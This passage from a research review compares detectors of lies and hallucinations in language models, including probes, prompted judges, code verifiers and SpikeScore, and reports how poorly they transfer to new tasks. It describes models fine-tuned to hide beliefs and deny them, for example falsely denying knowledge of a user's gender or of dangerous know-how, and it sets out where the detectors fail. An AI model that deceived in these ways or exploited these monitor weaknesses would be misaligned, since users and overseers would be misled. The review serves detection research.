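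The pressure might also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues found that some prompts appear to do this, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may still be saying what it believes in the new context. For example, a model playing a media officer may hold different beliefs while in that role. The "lie" label would then be wrong, and the detector would learn to spot a change of context.

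Random labelling mistakes can't be the main cause, because they would also have lowered the score of 0.95 on familiar error types. Labelling mistakes that are consistent within a setting could be the main cause, because a detector can learn to reproduce them. The experiments don't show how much each possible cause contributes.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used models whose beliefs were easier to check. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something while still mentioning it in their written reasoning. One believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

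Three detectors that use activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on lies that models had learned through fine-tuning. The researchers trained the detectors separately for each model, so an unfamiliar model can't explain the drop. Doubtful labels are also a less likely cause here than in the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues.

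Part of the drop came from badly placed thresholds. One probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, close to guessing, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers even though its threshold no longer separated them. A prompted judge that read the models' reasoning did best, at 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

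### The same probe on different tasks

Documents make it easier to say what counts as an error, but transfer is still uneven. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their Grounding Probes on *RAGTruth* alone and then tested them on HaluEval. The ranges cover the four observers, the models whose activations the probes read:

| Task | AUROC on *RAGTruth* | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
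| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not included | 0.682–0.804 |

For three of the four observers, the probe did better on HaluEval's questions than on *RAGTruth*'s. The difference may be due more to HaluEval than to the probe, because HaluEval's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones. Length is also a clue to errors in *RAGTruth*'s question answering, so the probe may have learned to use it there.

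The fall on summaries is harder to explain because the probe had trained on thousands of summaries, whereas dialogue was new to it. ChatGPT planted HaluEval's errors on request, while the errors in *RAGTruth* are natural. The articles and the style of the summaries also differ, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. An operator therefore can't assume that a verifier tested on one set of summaries will work on another. The default threshold also became less suitable on HaluEval, so decisions based on it would probably suffer more than the AUROCs suggest.

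### Checking code and tool output

Coding agents base their answers on program files, test results and the output of commands. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for checking such answers. It has 74,285 new examples, including code, tool output, research papers and Wikipedia pages.

The code examples started from real bug fixes in public projects. A language model proposed a small change that would make the fix wrong, such as replacing a real function name with an invented one, and a program made the change and recorded its position. Other changes used the wrong value or added behaviour nobody had requested. The projects in the test set did not appear in training.

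A verifier also needs enough evidence to recognise correct code. A fix may call a function defined in another file or an outside library. Without the definition, a real function looks the same as an invented one. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the relevant definitions to the source text.

These are the span scores on the code test:

| Verifier | Trained on the new benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
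|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large (396 million parameters) | no | 0.112 | 0.373 | 0.172 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | no | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.212 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion), prompted | no | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 |
| New token classifier (307 million) | yes | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned LFM2.5 (8 billion) | yes | 0.531 | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 (2 billion) | yes | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 |

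The verifiers without this training flagged far too much correct text. LettuceDetect-large had learned from *RAGTruth* to flag text that the documents don't support, and nearly 90% of the text it flagged here contained no error. Kovács and colleagues found that the prompted judges often flagged newly written code as unsupported instead of checking whether it followed from the request and the existing program. Telling Nemotron more about the task raised its F1 only from 0.186 to 0.216.

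Verifiers that judge whole answers had the same problem. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck caught every faulty answer with a precision of 0.50. Since half the answers in the test were faulty, it must have flagged nearly every answer, correct ones included. HHEM, Lynx and Granite Guardian had precisions between 0.50 and 0.53, little better than flagging at random.

The comparison favours the models trained on the benchmark because the same language model planted the errors in both the training and test code. These verifiers could therefore learn the patterns in that model's errors as well as the task. The researchers reviewed all the code test examples, which corrects wrong labels, but the errors are still artificial. LettuceDetect also processes at most 4,096 tokens, which may have been too few for some of the code. Neither the shared source of errors nor the token limit explains why the large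 prompted judges flagged so much correct code.

Even the best verifier had trouble with errors that use real names from the program. For example, a condition may test the wrong field even though that field exists and the code looks normal. To catch this, the verifier has to infer what the user wanted the code to do.

### More data, better-matched data, or a bigger model

Training on more varied errors didn't help the lie detectors. When Hopkins and colleagues combined several types of lie, the detectors did no better on the types they hadn't seen. When Cooney and colleagues used more varied training data for one of their probes, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Cooney and colleagues still recommend training on a wide range of deliberately deceptive models, though they have not yet tested this.

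Varied training data worked better for Kovács and colleagues, who trained one 2-billion-parameter model on code, tool output and ordinary documents together. Its F1 on whole *RAGTruth* responses was 81.8, compared with 79.2 for LettuceDetect-large, so training on the new formats didn't noticeably harm its performance on the old one. But its training data included every format in the test. Varied training data can increase the range of errors a verifier detects, but there is little evidence that it helps with kinds of error missing from that data.

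There is much stronger evidence that training on examples from the target setting helps. In the code test, the new token classifier scored almost three times as high as LettuceDetect-large, despite being smaller. The 8-billion-parameter model with the same training did no better than the new classifier, so the training data mattered more than model size.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) make a similar comparison for lies in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained a probe on a model's activations as it answered whether its last response had been deceptive. A probe trained on other lies averaged an AUROC of 0.41 on four test sets. When they trained a new probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, the average was 0.93. The first probe therefore failed even though the activations contained the information needed to detect the lies.

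On one of these sets, in which models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, an ordinary probe scored 0.13 to 0.14. Reversing its predictions would have given about 0.86. A false denial may look like an honest refusal, which would explain why the probe gave lower scores to lies. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also reports scores below chance when a detector is used on a new subject area, and argues that each area needs its own labelled examples.

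The number of examples needed may be small. The lie detectors made most of their improvement on familiar types within the first 400 examples. People could label that many in a few days, but they would first have to notice the new kind of error.

A larger base model helps with some kinds of error. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four worked better on prompted lies when the model being checked was more capable. But Nemotron, with 550 billion parameters, did much worse on code than the trained classifier with 307 million, apparently because size can't make up for a wrong definition of what counts as an error.

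### Looking for instability instead of familiar errors

Another approach uses a signal that changes less from task to task. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a detector that measures how a model responds to perturbations. After training only on trivia questions, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 on reading-comprehension questions and reached 0.85 for one model.

SpikeScore, which Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, looks for sudden changes in a conversation. It works like this:

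1. The generator answers a question.
2. A program asks 19 follow-up questions, and the generator answers each one with the whole conversation in view.
3. SAPLMA, the classifier that reads a generator's activations, gives each of the 20 answers a score for how likely it is to be hallucinated.
4. The program finds the sharpest spike or dip in the scores.

If Sₖ is the score of answer k, the formula is

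SpikeScore = maxₖ |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

SpikeScore is 0 for three scores that climb steadily, such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 1.2 for scores that jump from 0.3 to 0.9 and back to 0.3. The idea is that a model is more likely to contradict itself later if it starts with an invented answer, whatever the subject. SAPLMA's scores may be misleading on an unfamiliar task, but SpikeScore depends on how sharply they change, not on how high they are.

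Deng and colleagues trained the classifier on one of six datasets, which range from trivia to mathematics, and tested it on the other five. They repeated this for each dataset. These are the average AUROCs:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA alone | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| InterrogateLLM, which needs no training | 0.650 | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.683 |
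| ICR Probe, designed for transfer | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

SAPLMA alone did worse than a training-free method, so training on the wrong task can be worse than not training. Adding SpikeScore raised SAPLMA's average by about 0.18 to 0.21. SpikeScore's advantage over ICR Probe was small for the smaller model in each of the table's pairs and about 0.04 for the larger one.

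SpikeScore was also tested on retrieval-augmented generation, after the classifier had been trained only on questions from conversations about a given text. On new answers to *RAGTruth* prompts, SpikeScore reached 0.763 to 0.854, compared with 0.587 to 0.634 for SAPLMA alone.

Deng and colleagues support the method with a mathematical bound. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the average SpikeScore of hallucinated answers was more than twice that of correct ones. If correct answers have an average of m, their standard deviation was at most 0.2m, and that of hallucinated answers was at most 2.5 times as large, or 0.5m. The difference between a random hallucinated answer and a random correct one then has a mean of at least m and a variance of at most 0.25m² + 0.04m² = 0.29m². A standard inequality gives

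P(hallucinated answer scores higher) ≥ 1 / (1 + 0.29) ≈ 0.775

This probability is the AUROC. However, the bound is calculated from averages and spreads measured on these datasets, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a new one. It also applies to the five test sets combined. When the researchers scored each set separately and averaged the results, the same model's AUROC was as low as 0.745.

SpikeScore is also slow, because it needs 19 extra answers for every answer it checks. It depends on access to the generator because SAPLMA needs the generator's activations, which commercial providers don't normally release. A version that uses only word probabilities averaged 0.674 to 0.716, but many commercial services don't provide those in full either. An observer model could perhaps score the follow-up answers instead, since it needs only their text, but Deng and colleagues didn't test this.
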